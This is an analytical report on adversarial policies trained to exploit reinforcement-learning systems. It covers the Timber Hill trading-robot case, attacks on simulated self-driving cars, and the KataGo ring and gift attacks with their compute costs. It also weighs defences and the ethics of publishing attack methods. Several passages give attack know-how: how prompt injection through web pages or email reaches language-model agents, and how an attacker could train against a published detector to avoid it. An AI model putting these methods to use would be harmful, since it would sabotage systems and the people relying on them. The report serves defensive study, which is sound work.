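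Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, and that each purchase from it, whatever the size, raises both prices by one krone. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101. He then buys ten shares each at 102, 103, 104 and 105, which raises the robot's buying price to 104. He sells it the 1,000 shares at that price. The robot lowers its prices by one krone, and he sells the remaining 40 shares at 103. His profit is 2,980 kroner.

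The traders also did this in reverse, pushing the price down before buying shares back. The scheme needed thinly traded shares, because other buyers and sellers would have disturbed the pattern, and each round had to finish within minutes. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances and the other with 30. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner.

Timber Hill's robot met every condition for misuse except that it was not a learned policy. People had programmed its responses, and the traders who acted against it did not use reinforcement learning either. They needed very little practice. According to Information Age, one of them told a newspaper, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

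The traders grossed about $46,000 and $30,000, at the exchange rate of the time of roughly 5.3 kroner to the dollar. Neither sum would have covered the $53,400 calculated earlier for the fully trained cyclic attacker. An attacker for a simple trading robot would presumably cost much less, but the traders did not need one. Training would help only against a policy whose mistakes are too complicated to spot by watching. Someone training an attacker would not need to know whether the target policy was learned, since black-box training works the same way in either case.

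The traders set off several automatic alarms in the Oslo exchange's surveillance system, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. A court gave both men suspended prison sentences, but an appeal court acquitted them, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*.

The lead judge in Norway's Supreme Court found that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation but concluded, with some doubt, that they were lawful. The men had traded openly and on a small scale, expert witnesses said that the market accepted such behaviour, and the trades had led Timber Hill to stop adjusting its prices so irrationally. She also thought that a firm might sensibly choose an imperfect robot and treat occasional losses to observant traders as a cost of doing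 business. A large fund that moved prices for everyone could not rely on most of this reasoning.

### Bystanders on the road

On a road, an attacker doesn't have to compete with the policy it attacks. Peng and colleagues imagine a company that wants a rival's self-driving cars to crash, and train "neutral" agents that take no part in the victim's task. These agents see only part of the scene and don't know the victim's reward. They earn reward for visible signs that the victim is failing, such as damage or delay.

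Because the attackers cannot see everything, they cannot calculate this reward at each step. A second network estimates it from what they have seen so far. Once an episode is over, the outcome gives a total reward $R$, and training adjusts the network to reduce

$$\left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat r_t\right)^2,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is its estimate for step $t$ and $l$ is the number of steps. The network thus learns to divide the final result among the moments that led up to it.

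In four tasks built in the strategy game StarCraft II, the victims' success rate fell from at least 95% to at most 10%. The driving tests used a simple simulator. On a motorway with three victims, three attackers and two other cars, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with one victim, three attackers and two other cars, it fell from 72% to 28%. (The paper's introduction gives somewhat smaller drops of 80% and 40%.)

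We cannot tell from these numbers whether the attacking cars exploit a quirk in the victim's policy or merely get in the way. Getting in the way may not be hard when three of the six or eight vehicles are attackers. The masking test on the 2019 robots distinguished between these explanations for the runner, and a similar test would be useful here.

The amount of practice an attacker needs is the main obstacle to using the method on real roads. On one StarCraft II map, the attackers needed 2 million episodes to learn, and 18 million with an older type of reward. If a road attack also took 2 million episodes, each lasting one minute, practising with real cars day and night would take almost four years, so the attacker would instead need a simulator containing a good copy of the victim. Peng and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their attackers succeed against victims trained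 with a different algorithm.

A fraudster who wants a collision for the insurance money could more easily brake sharply in front of a car, whether a person or software is driving it. A trained attacker would be worth the effort only if it could cause crashes that looked like the victim's fault, or find a manoeuvre that worked on every car of one make.

### Robots, drones and language models

Outsiders can't easily tell how many machines use a learned policy to make decisions. Peng and colleagues (2025) cite successes of reinforcement learning in robotics, driving and the training of language models, but success in research doesn't show that a product is in use.

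Attackers often have difficulty getting access to robots and drones. A warehouse robot works behind locked doors, and a stranger who got in could unplug it instead of attacking its policy. Drones are easier to approach, but someone can jam a drone's signals or shoot it down without knowing anything about its policy. An army might still want an attack that worked on a whole fleet and left no obvious trace, and it could practise on captured or purchased drones. Whether such an attack would work is unknown. The humanoids that fell over in 2019 existed only in a simulator, and outside the simulator an attacker would have to cope with wind, worn parts and imperfect sensors.

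Language-model agents are programs that use a language model to browse the web, write code or send messages for a user. Attackers can reach them easily, since anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can put text in front of an agent. An attacker can practise by buying the same service as everyone else, although the provider may notice or update the model. The attacker could gain a payment or private data.

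Writing misleading instructions by hand and seeing which ones work is easier than training an attacker to write them. Training one would make sense if the handwritten instructions stopped working, or if someone wanted to attack on a large scale. It would also be hard to tell whether such an attack had exploited a weakness caused by reinforcement learning, because the weakness could come from the text that the language model learned from earlier.

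### Who would have a reason to do it

How reliable an attack has to be depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, bringing a gain $G$, and otherwise causes a loss $L$. Repeated attempts pay off on average if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{G}{L} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

An attacker who succeeds as often as the Go expert, who won 14 of 15 games, profits on average if the gain from a success is more than one fourteenth of the loss from a failure. At a 3.5% success rate, the gain must be nearly 28 times the loss. But a saboteur may need only one success, and if attempts are independent, a 3.5% success rate gives a slightly better than even chance of at least one in 20 tries. A low transfer rate therefore protects better against people seeking a steady income than against people trying to cause one accident.

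The table compares five kinds of attacker. Its entries are judgements based on the cases and costs above, not survey results.

| Attacker | Motive | Access and practice | Budget | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | Rank or prizes | As many games as they like, often on their own copy | Small | Let a strong bot play for them |
| Fraudsters | Money | Can deal with the system, but failed attempts cost money and may raise alarms | As large as the expected return justifies | Watch for simple patterns; deceive people instead |
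| Competitors | A rival's public failure | Can buy the product and test it in private | Large | Publicise faults that ordinary testing finds |
| States | Military or political advantage | Captured or purchased equipment, and their own simulators | Very large | Jamming, hacking or physical force |
| Pranksters | Attention or amusement | Whatever the public can reach | Very small | Copy a trick someone else has found |

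States could already pay for any of the training runs described earlier, so a cheaper attack method changes little for them. Competitors could too, but a company caught causing crashes would have a lot to lose. Cheats and pranksters are unlikely to train anything when they can reuse a finished bot or a published trick.

Cheaper training could matter most to organised fraudsters. They have a direct motive and some money, but they give up when an attack costs more than it returns. Trading is the most plausible setting for them, if they can find a learned policy to trade against and practise on it without losing more than they later gain.

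### How attacks hold up outside the laboratory

A trained attacker can stop working when its victim changes slightly. As the passing attacker trained against the newest version of KataGo, its win rate against an older, weaker version fell from over 90% to around 22%. The attacker also did worse when KataGo searched more, winning only 8% of games at 16 visits per move, even when it fully simulated KataGo's search. Outside the laboratory, an attacker may not know its victim's version or settings.

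Even if an attacker is brittle, the weakness it exploits may last longer. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its problem with rings before their attack. After they published the method, people used it against different programs, with different settings, in ordinary online games.

An attacker can exploit some weaknesses without training a policy. When the same older version of KataGo played without search and without the extra rule about passing, it lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. It became much harder to beat once it used at least four visits per move.

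The ring trick probably transferred so well because it exploits a mistake that a person can understand and describe. A person can also understand and describe the Timber Hill robot's response to small trades. An attack that depends on the exact angles of a humanoid's joints is much harder to pass on. For a self-driving car, the equivalent of the ring trick would be a manoeuvre that any driver could perform and that several makes of car responded to wrongly. Peng and colleagues do not establish whether their attacking cars learned such a manoeuvre.

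## What a warned developer can do

A developer who learns of such a weakness may be able to remove it with a fix. Often the best available option is a mitigation, which makes attacks harder or less damaging but leaves the weakness in place. The developer can also withdraw the policy from use, everywhere or only in the situations where it fails.

Suppose someone tells the maker of the draughts app that it blunders after a certain opening, and the maker programs in the right reply. This fixes the problem if the app only went wrong in that opening. But if the app misjudges a whole family of positions, and the opening was just the easiest way to reach one, the customer will find another way. To find out which is true, the maker has to train a new attacker against the patched app, because testing against the old attacker shows only that the old attacker no longer works.

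A private warning helps most when a fix exists, because the developer can install the fix before anyone else hears of the weakness. A developer with only a mitigation can use the time before the weakness becomes public to make attacks harder. A company that runs the policy on its own servers can withdraw it, but the developers of a free program such as KataGo cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

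Tseng and colleagues define a measure that helps to separate fixes from mitigations. Take a policy $\pi$ that uses a fixed amount of computing per move. Let $c(\tau)$ be the compute that a training procedure $\tau$ needs, and $w(\tau)$ the share of games that the resulting attacker wins against $\pi$, using no more computing per move than $\pi$ does. The policy's resistance at level $p$ is the compute needed for the cheapest attacker that wins at least a share $1-p$ of its games:

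$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\tau}\{\, c(\tau) : w(\tau) \ge 1-p \,\}.$$

A mitigation raises $R_p$. At $p = 0.5$, $R_p$ can't exceed the resources the developer used to train $\pi$, because anyone who repeats that training gets a player that wins half its games against $\pi$. If a developer could fix every weakness, attackers would have no way to win with fewer resources than it takes to train a player as good as $\pi$. Nobody can try every training procedure, so a successful attack shows only that $R_p$ is no higher than the resources that attack used.

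### A rule written by hand

The rule that stopped the passing attacker let KataGo pass only when all its legal moves were inside its own "pass-alive" territory, which is territory the opponent could not take even if KataGo passed on every turn. The attacker lost 1,000 straight games against KataGo with this rule, so its true win rate was below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when neither side searched, and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits per move. These results correspond to a loss of about 30 Elo points.

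This fixed the passing weakness because a person could state both the mistake and the correct behaviour. A person could also state both for the broker Timber Hill's robot, which only had to stop reacting to a ten-share purchase as strongly as to a large one. A rule for the ring trick would be harder to write because it would have to recognise rings of any shape and judge when they were in danger, a judgement that KataGo's network gets wrong.

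A fix for one weakness can lead an attacker towards a worse one. The KataGo researchers introduced the rule to keep their attackers from getting stuck on the passing trick, and this led them to the ring trick, according to *Pass attack*, a page on their website.

Rules can also make a policy easier to attack. One of the attackers trained by Tseng and colleagues began its games by passing several times. When the attacker did this as Black, KataGo could have won immediately by passing too, but one of its settings prevented it from passing. With the setting turned off, the attack no longer worked as Black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that training would then have produced another attack.

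### Retraining on the attack

KataGo's developer used adversarial training to defend against the cyclic attacker. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08% (one in 1,250), have started from positions where a player is partway through the cyclic attack. KataGo plays both sides from there, and its network learns from the results which rings of stones are in danger. Because nearly all the other games are ordinary, the program keeps its general strength.

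The old attacker's win rate fell steadily. By May 2023 it won only 119 of 2,050 games against the newest network without search, and none of 50 at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the retrained networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still using a version of the ring trick. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games. That sample is small, and the true win rate was probably somewhere between 7% and 33%.

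Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make an attack infeasible for anyone. Tseng and colleagues tested networks that had received more than twice as much, and beat them too. In the table, the extra training is the amount each attacker needed beyond that of the attacker it started from, and the total includes the training of all its predecessors. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the other two from Tseng and colleagues.

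| KataGo network | Extra GPU-days | Total GPU-days | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | 2,223 | 2,223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 3,378 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 3,671 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Tseng and colleagues summarise this part of their work by saying that further training took an attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the compute used for the defence. They do not state the search setting for the 92% figure, which is well above the win rates they report at 4,096 visits or more.

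The extra training needed fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 293, although one would hope to see it rise after a year of further defence. Tseng and colleagues guess that the December 2023 attacker trained slowly because its curriculum was long and because it happened upon a narrow version of the trick that was hard to improve. They don't think the later network was easier to exploit. Still, someone who already had the May 2023 attacker could train it to beat the May 2024 network for about $7,000, at the dollar per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

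The December 2023 network also had a weakness that did not involve rings. Another new attacker, which took 1,697 extra GPU-days, got KataGo to give away two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then kept KataGo from recapturing a stone it needed, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman.

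Retraining worked well against both of these attackers once KataGo's developer had examples of their play. He added positions from their games to the training data in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. The May 2024 attacker in the table beat the retrained network using a larger and more elongated ring.

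### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A developer can search for the next attack itself rather than wait for outsiders to find it. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they first trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. During its own training in each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself.

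KataGo quickly learned to beat each new attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it stayed strong against the earlier ones. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers were weak players by ordinary standards. The defence also lowered its strength by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, and the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games.

After the ninth round of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker once more. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, took 26% as much compute as the defended program's. An outsider could not easily have copied this attacker, because each round of its training started from the attacker the defenders had trained in the previous round.

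To imitate an outsider, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the cyclic attacker, from before it formed rings, and trained it only against the final KataGo. Using less than 5% of the defended program's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. A second attacker, which started from the finished cyclic attacker, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

So repeated retraining combined with deep search was a useful mitigation against outsiders, at least for as long as these attackers trained. It is hard to know how much longer it would have lasted. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The 81% attacker had levelled off when its training stopped, and might have stayed there or made a similar jump.

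All nine rounds produced versions of the ring trick. The attackers varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who knew how to beat one version could almost certainly have beaten them all, but KataGo had to learn nearly every one separately.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from the network's convolutional design. If so, a different design might remove it. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which information can pass directly between distant parts of the board. With deep search, the program reached the level of top professionals, and it won two of three games against professional players.

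The original cyclic attacker, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained attacker also did well against a convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained in a similar way, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. The researchers leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better, and cite concurrent work in which a hybrid of the convolutional and transformer designs was more resistant to ring positions but still vulnerable.

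KataGo has since begun using transformers. Its public training log records the first official release to support them on 29 July 2026, and the first transformer networks joined the main training run on 25 August. The log describes these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure ordinary strength, not how the new networks would fare against an attacker trained on them. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The new networks have had far more training than the transformer Tseng and colleagues built, but the experiment with that transformer gives little reason to expect that the new design alone has removed the weakness.

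### More search

Deeper search gives a program more chances to detect a mistake before making it, but it helps less when the problem lies further ahead. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a general account of the three defences, explains that search counters the gift attack more easily than the ring trick because the gift attack exploits a blind spot only two or three moves deep.

Using search to mitigate the ring trick takes a lot of computation. Even at ten million visits, KataGo lost most of its games to the cyclic attacker, and a search that deep takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. A self-driving car has to act much faster. Tseng and colleagues also found that a defended program needed more search to beat their strongest attackers than to beat a copy of itself, although the attackers were poor players.

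### Rotation and routine updates

A developer can also keep several policies and switch between them, so that an attacker cannot adapt to any one. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two simulated games where a team of predators chases a team of prey. The predators were the victims, and the attacker controlled the prey and saw only part of the game.

When the attacker could practise against every policy in the pool, rotation changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3% in every setting. The derivation at the start of this report suggests why. If the developer picks a policy at random before each game, and the pool and the odds stay the same, the attacker faces a single fixed victim with a random element and can learn to beat it like any other.

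When the attacker could reach only a third of the policies, the attack was about 13% weaker on average across 30 settings (calculated here from the individual results). The results ranged from 43% weaker to 10% stronger. Rotation therefore helps if the developer can keep most of the pool away from the attacker, and probably helps more if the policies have different weaknesses. Ma and colleagues recommend making the pool more varied and regularly replacing its policies.

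They also retrained the predators against the attackers over five rounds, but this failed to stop new attacks. Continuing to train the deployed policy had only a small effect, which they attribute to the policy being very similar before and after the extra training.

The Go results suggest the same about routine updates. Tseng and colleagues trained the ring attacker against networks from late 2023. It worked against every network of the same design that they tried, until KataGo's developer added positions from the attacker's games to the training data. Updates had more effect on the gift attacker, which did much worse against other versions than against its intended victim. But KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the gift positions too, so they still had the weakness even though the attacker did worse against them.

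Once a better version exists, online services can install it quickly. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, moved to KataGo's strongest transformer network within about a week of the network's release, according to its announcement, *Transformers are here*. People who run their own copies update when they choose.

### Spotting an attack and limiting practice

Attackers often behave strangely, so a developer might try to detect them. Ma and colleagues found that their victims' internal activations looked very different when the opponent was an attacker. Wang and colleagues found that a few channels in one layer of KataGo's network responded differently when a ring was present. A detector might use such signals, although neither group built one. KataGo's confidence would be a poor signal because it drops too late.

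If attacks were rare, most alarms from even an accurate detector would be false. Suppose that one game in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of ordinary games. About 99 of every 100 alarms would then be false. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the program search more deeply, but not if it makes a car stop on a motorway. An attacker who can practise against the detector as well as the policy may learn to avoid setting it off.

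A developer should find it easier to notice an attacker's training than a single attack, because training takes so many games. If a Go service allowed each account 50 games a day, the cyclic attacker's training games would take one account 55 years. But 100 accounts could play them in about seven months, so a limit works only if the service can also stop people from opening accounts in bulk.

Such limits don't protect a program that people can download, and they do little to stop someone who has read about the ring trick and needs only one game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. This would deprive the attacker of a fixed target, but they did not test it. A safety-critical system would also no longer be running the policy its developer had validated.

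### Handing over to a person or a simpler controller

People have little trouble with the positions that defeat KataGo. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against their attacks virtually every time, for example by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the ring is in danger. One of their definitions of robustness builds on this. They call a system "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could never get a consistently and substantially better result by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. None of the defended programs met this standard.

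In real use, no all-knowing observer chooses when to step in. A person watching KataGo at 99% confidence has no obvious reason to intervene unless they have been told to watch for rings. A warning therefore has some value even when the developer cannot change the policy, if the developer passes it on to the people supervising the policy and they have time to act.

A simpler controller could take over when things happen too fast for a person to respond. As a comparison in the *SUB-PLAY* experiments, Ma and colleagues took an attacker trained against the learned predators and had it play against predators that followed simple hand-written rules.

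| Predators | Catch rate against rule-following prey | Catch rate against the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 84–94% | 49–59% |
| Hand-written rules | 23–30% | 28–44% |

The attack did not lower the catch rate of the rule-following predators, but the learned policy still caught more prey under attack than the rule-following predators did, so a developer who switched to the rule-following controller in this case would have done worse. The attacker had also never trained against the rule-following predators, and might have found weaknesses in them if it had.

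A simple controller makes more sense when it has an easier job than the policy it replaces. For example, a trading bot can stop quoting prices, and a warehouse robot can stand still. Switching to such a controller limits the damage from an attack but doesn't make the attack less likely to succeed, and it helps a saboteur whose only goal is to stop the machine.

### What a guarantee would need

Ideally, a developer could prove that no attacker can succeed. For an image classifier, the developer can at least state what to prove, namely that no change to the picture below a certain size alters the answer. Such a guarantee would not protect against an adversarial policy, whose legal moves can change the situation as much as the rules allow. Tseng and colleagues note that it is not obvious what robustness should mean for a Go program, and the three definitions they propose are all measured by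 experiment.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a proof would have to show that the policy's exploitability is close to zero. Rudolph and colleagues do this with exact calculations for games small enough to work through completely. Board size seems to matter in Go as well. Tseng and colleagues' attackers did not win with their characteristic tricks on boards smaller than 11×11. Their wins on 7×7 and 8×8 boards looked like ordinary games, probably won thanks to a scoring rule that favoured them. KataGo's developer considers 8×8 Go tentatively but not rigorously solved, so there may be few mistakes left to exploit on boards that small.

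For larger games, some training methods aim for an equilibrium more directly than ordinary self-play does. Tseng and colleagues point to DeepNash, which approximates one in the board game Stratego, and to methods that train a population of players. They suggest that such methods might find and remove weaknesses like the ring trick without being shown them. They did not try this in Go, and approximating an equilibrium well enough to play strongly does not prove that nobody can exploit the weaknesses that remain.

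### The price of the next attack

Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train KataGo to resist its attackers and 5,114 to train the attackers, about 18 times as much. But an attacker needs only one version of a weakness that still works, so the developer has to deal with all of them, including those nobody has found yet.

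The defences made it more expensive to develop an attack from scratch. The attacker that beat KataGo's May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days in all, or about $88,100 at the assumed rental price, compared with $53,400 for the original cyclic attacker. Cheaper methods may exist that nobody has tried. A Go expert also reproduced several of the new attacks by hand against the defended programs, so people can still copy some of the results for free.

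A developer would have to find new versions of an attack before outsiders do, but Tseng and colleagues ran out of compute after nine rounds. They used nearly all of it to train attackers, and therefore recommend developing attack methods that need less compute so that a program can train against many more attacks. Outsiders could use the same methods to look for versions the developer missed.

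## The case for publishing an attack method and the case for withholding it

A research result is dual use if it could make it easier both to protect a system and to cause harm. A more efficient attack method meets this definition because it helps both developers and outsiders. But almost all research meets it, and so does a faster graphics card, so a researcher cannot decide whether to publish from the label alone.

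Biologists and their funders have a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. The United States government's 2012 policy applied the term to life-science research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misuse to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The policy limited oversight to 15 named pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a disease more transmissible. Research therefore falls into this category only if someone could misuse the results with little further work and the harm would be serious and widespread.

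### A faster trainer and a drone attacker

Suppose a researcher makes attacker training twice as fast, and the new program finds only weaknesses the old one also found. The program is dual use. It halves the budget an attacker needs, from $53,400 to $26,700 for the fully trained cyclic attacker against KataGo at the rental price assumed earlier. But it is not of concern by the biologists' standard, because nobody can misapply it directly. Its users still need a victim, enough access to practise against that victim, and something to gain.

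Five successive improvements that each doubled training speed would make training 32 times as fast, although none of them would look alarming alone. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discuss this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and suggest that AI researchers be ready to assess a whole strand of research on its merits, not only individual papers.

Suppose another researcher trains a single attacker, a small drone whose movements make one model of delivery drone fly into the ground. Anyone with the attacker's weights and a suitable aircraft could use it the same day. If thousands of these delivery drones fly over busy streets, the attacker comes close to meeting the biologists' definition. Unlike a pathogen, it cannot spread by itself, and it works only against machines that run this controller. Few people besides the delivery drone's maker and operators could use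 it to protect anyone.

### Hazards and who benefits from them

The risk in both cases is an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his typology, distinguishes specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from general ideas that are risky even without the details. It also includes attention hazards, which come from drawing people's attention to something already known.

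The weights of the drone attacker would be a data hazard. The ring trick in Go is an idea hazard, because a strong player could use the trick without the attacker's code. A news story about a trick that had gone unnoticed in a technical paper would be an attention hazard.

These categories describe how information can do harm, but a researcher also has to weigh that harm against the protection a publication could provide. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, an attacker gains from a publication if they would not otherwise have obtained the knowledge and are able to apply it. A defender gains under the same conditions, but protection also requires that people work on a solution, that a solution exists, and that it can reach everyone affected.

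Shevlane and Dafoe expect the largest effect on attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the research but not to have done it themselves. For a faster training algorithm, these would be people who can run and adjust someone else's training code but could not have invented the algorithm.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

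Their reasoning only partly fits attacks on reinforcement learning policies. The weakness is in software, which its developer can change. But a software patch normally removes the flaw, whereas the defences tried on KataGo did not stop newly trained attackers. Neither the optimism of computer security nor the pessimism about social habits fully applies, so each argument for and against publishing needs to be checked separately.

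### Whether attackers would find it anyway

The usual first argument for publishing is that secrecy achieves nothing, because attackers will discover the method themselves. For example, two Norwegian day traders independently found the same flaw in a broker's robot.

While Wang and colleagues were working on their attack on KataGo, Timbers and colleagues developed a very similar way to train attackers. Wang and colleagues describe both methods as adaptations of the training procedure of AlphaZero, an earlier game-playing program. Timbers and colleagues attacked a private replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move.

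Two well-resourced research groups had the same idea at about the same time, so withholding one paper would not have kept the method secret for long. This is weaker evidence that criminals would have found it, since they may have neither the expertise nor the interest. The ring weakness, by contrast, seems to have gone unexploited for about three years of public use. This is to be expected if, as Wang and colleagues argue, self-play tends to find the easy exploits during training and make the program immune to them, so that the remaining ones are hard to find. An outsider without a good method is then less likely to stumble on one.

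Software security has the best data on independent rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws with no public fix. They obtained the exploits, which covered 2002 to 2016, from a private group they call BUSBY, and checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and made public.

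| Period | Share of the stockpile that others found and disclosed |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| One year | 5.76% |
| 14 years (all the data) | 40% |

(The first two figures are medians over many periods of that length.)

The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. If flaws became public at a steady 5.76% a year, about one in nine would be public within two years. The argument that attackers would find a flaw anyway therefore looks weak over a typical embargo and much stronger over a decade.

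But Jason Healey of Columbia University objects, according to The Intercept (2017), that Ablon and Bogart could count only rediscoveries that became public, while critics of secret stockpiles worry about other governments and criminals who find a flaw and keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the collection is small and may be unusual, but also suggests that the measure could overestimate the danger from secret rivals.

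These numbers may also underestimate rediscovery when the target is a trained policy. Ablon and Bogart suggest that overlap was low partly because different groups looked for different flaws with different techniques. Attackers who run the same published training code against the same frozen policy differ much less in their approach. Tseng and colleagues found that most of the reliable attacks their programs discovered were versions of the ring trick. If that is typical, people who use the same method will tend to find the same weakness, so publishing a method could make unpublished weaknesses more likely to be rediscovered.

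A state could probably reproduce most of this research, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue for considering the whole population of wrongdoers, most of whom have less talent and computing power. They also reject the argument that researchers may as well publish because another group soon will. If every researcher reasoned that way, the whole field would publish everything. They suggest that each researcher instead ask what decision they want the whole field to adopt. That is a good question for a conference or a funder, but a lone researcher who withholds a method when nobody else does gains a short delay at most.

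### Pressure on developers

Many people in computer security believe that companies ignore flaws until the public hears about them. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. They found that public disclosure made an unpatched flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to be patched at any given moment. If that likelihood stays constant over time, disclosure would cut an average wait of five months to about two.

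This is good evidence that publicity leads vendors to release patches sooner. It is weaker evidence that developers act only under pressure, because vendors also patched undisclosed flaws. KataGo's developer cooperated with Wang and colleagues, who gave him game records for training, and he independently confirmed both weaknesses. He started retraining after they had published an early version of their paper, so nobody can tell whether a private message would have had the same effect.

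A company with more to lose might delay a fix. Retraining a driving policy means repeating its safety tests, and a manager who has heard of a weakness from only one researcher may wait for the next scheduled release. Publicity gives the company a reason to act sooner, but so can the prospect of publicity, since a researcher can set a date and publish if the company hasn't acted by then. The need for pressure is therefore a reason to be willing to publish eventually, but not necessarily immediately.

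### Attacks as material for defence

Defence research depends on attacks more directly in reinforcement learning than in some other fields, because an attacker trained against a policy produces the games a developer needs to retrain that policy. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of nuclear engineering, where a blueprint for a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Sharing these games privately with the developer works for a known weakness in one program. But Tseng and colleagues also identify two broader gaps, in getting defences to generalise beyond the attacks used in training and in making that training more diverse. Researchers who want to work on those gaps need attack methods to test ideas against. The person who solves the problem may be a student the original researchers have never heard of, so they couldn't send her the method privately.

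Defensive research can also help attackers. A group at the University of Washington built Grover, a program that wrote fake news articles, so that people could learn to detect them. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the group used its detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. Someone could likewise train an attacker against a published detector of strange opponents, making its attacks harder to detect. The case for publishing attacks is stronger where defenders can keep retraining than where they publish a defence once and leave it in place.

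### What users can do with the knowledge

People who depend on a policy benefit from knowing where it fails. Go players use KataGo to review their own games, and a student who trusts its judgement of a ring of stones may be misled. A company choosing a warehouse robot might reject a model if it knew that the robot fell over when somebody lay down nearby, but the maker has an obvious motive not to disclose this.

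Knowledge helps these people only if they can act on it. The Go student can ignore KataGo's evaluation of rings, and the owner of a self-driving car can drive it himself. But a pedestrian who learns that passing cars have a weakness can do very little. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that, with fake text, telling people to decide for themselves is less appealing if nobody has a good way to decide.

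A warning can sometimes omit the attack method. A robot's buyer needs to know that the machine is unreliable around people on the floor, but doesn't need the code that trained the attacker. In Go, the warning and the method are hard to separate. A student benefits from knowing that KataGo misjudges rings of stones, but an opponent can use the same information to work out what to build.

### Who publication recruits

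Those who favor withholding an attack method argue first that publishing it leads to attacks by people who would never have attacked anything without it. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on software flaws that the finder disclosed to everyone at once (full disclosure) with attacks on flaws that the finder disclosed first to the software's maker or security firms and later to the public (limited disclosure).

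In an article for LSE's business review, Mitra and Ransbotham describe comparing full and limited disclosure using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more targets but ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same as under limited disclosure. They interpret the earlier end as a sign that publicity also speeds up countermeasures, since attackers drop a flaw once attacks on it stop working. For this reason, they do not present the result as a victory for limited disclosure.

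The comparison was between two routes by which flaws became public, so it cannot show whether publication leads to more attacks than if nobody had published. The equal totals also may not carry over to trained policies. Firms can install a countermeasure that makes attackers give up and move to another flaw, but if a policy's defences only lower an attacker's chances, attacks could still start early without also ending early.

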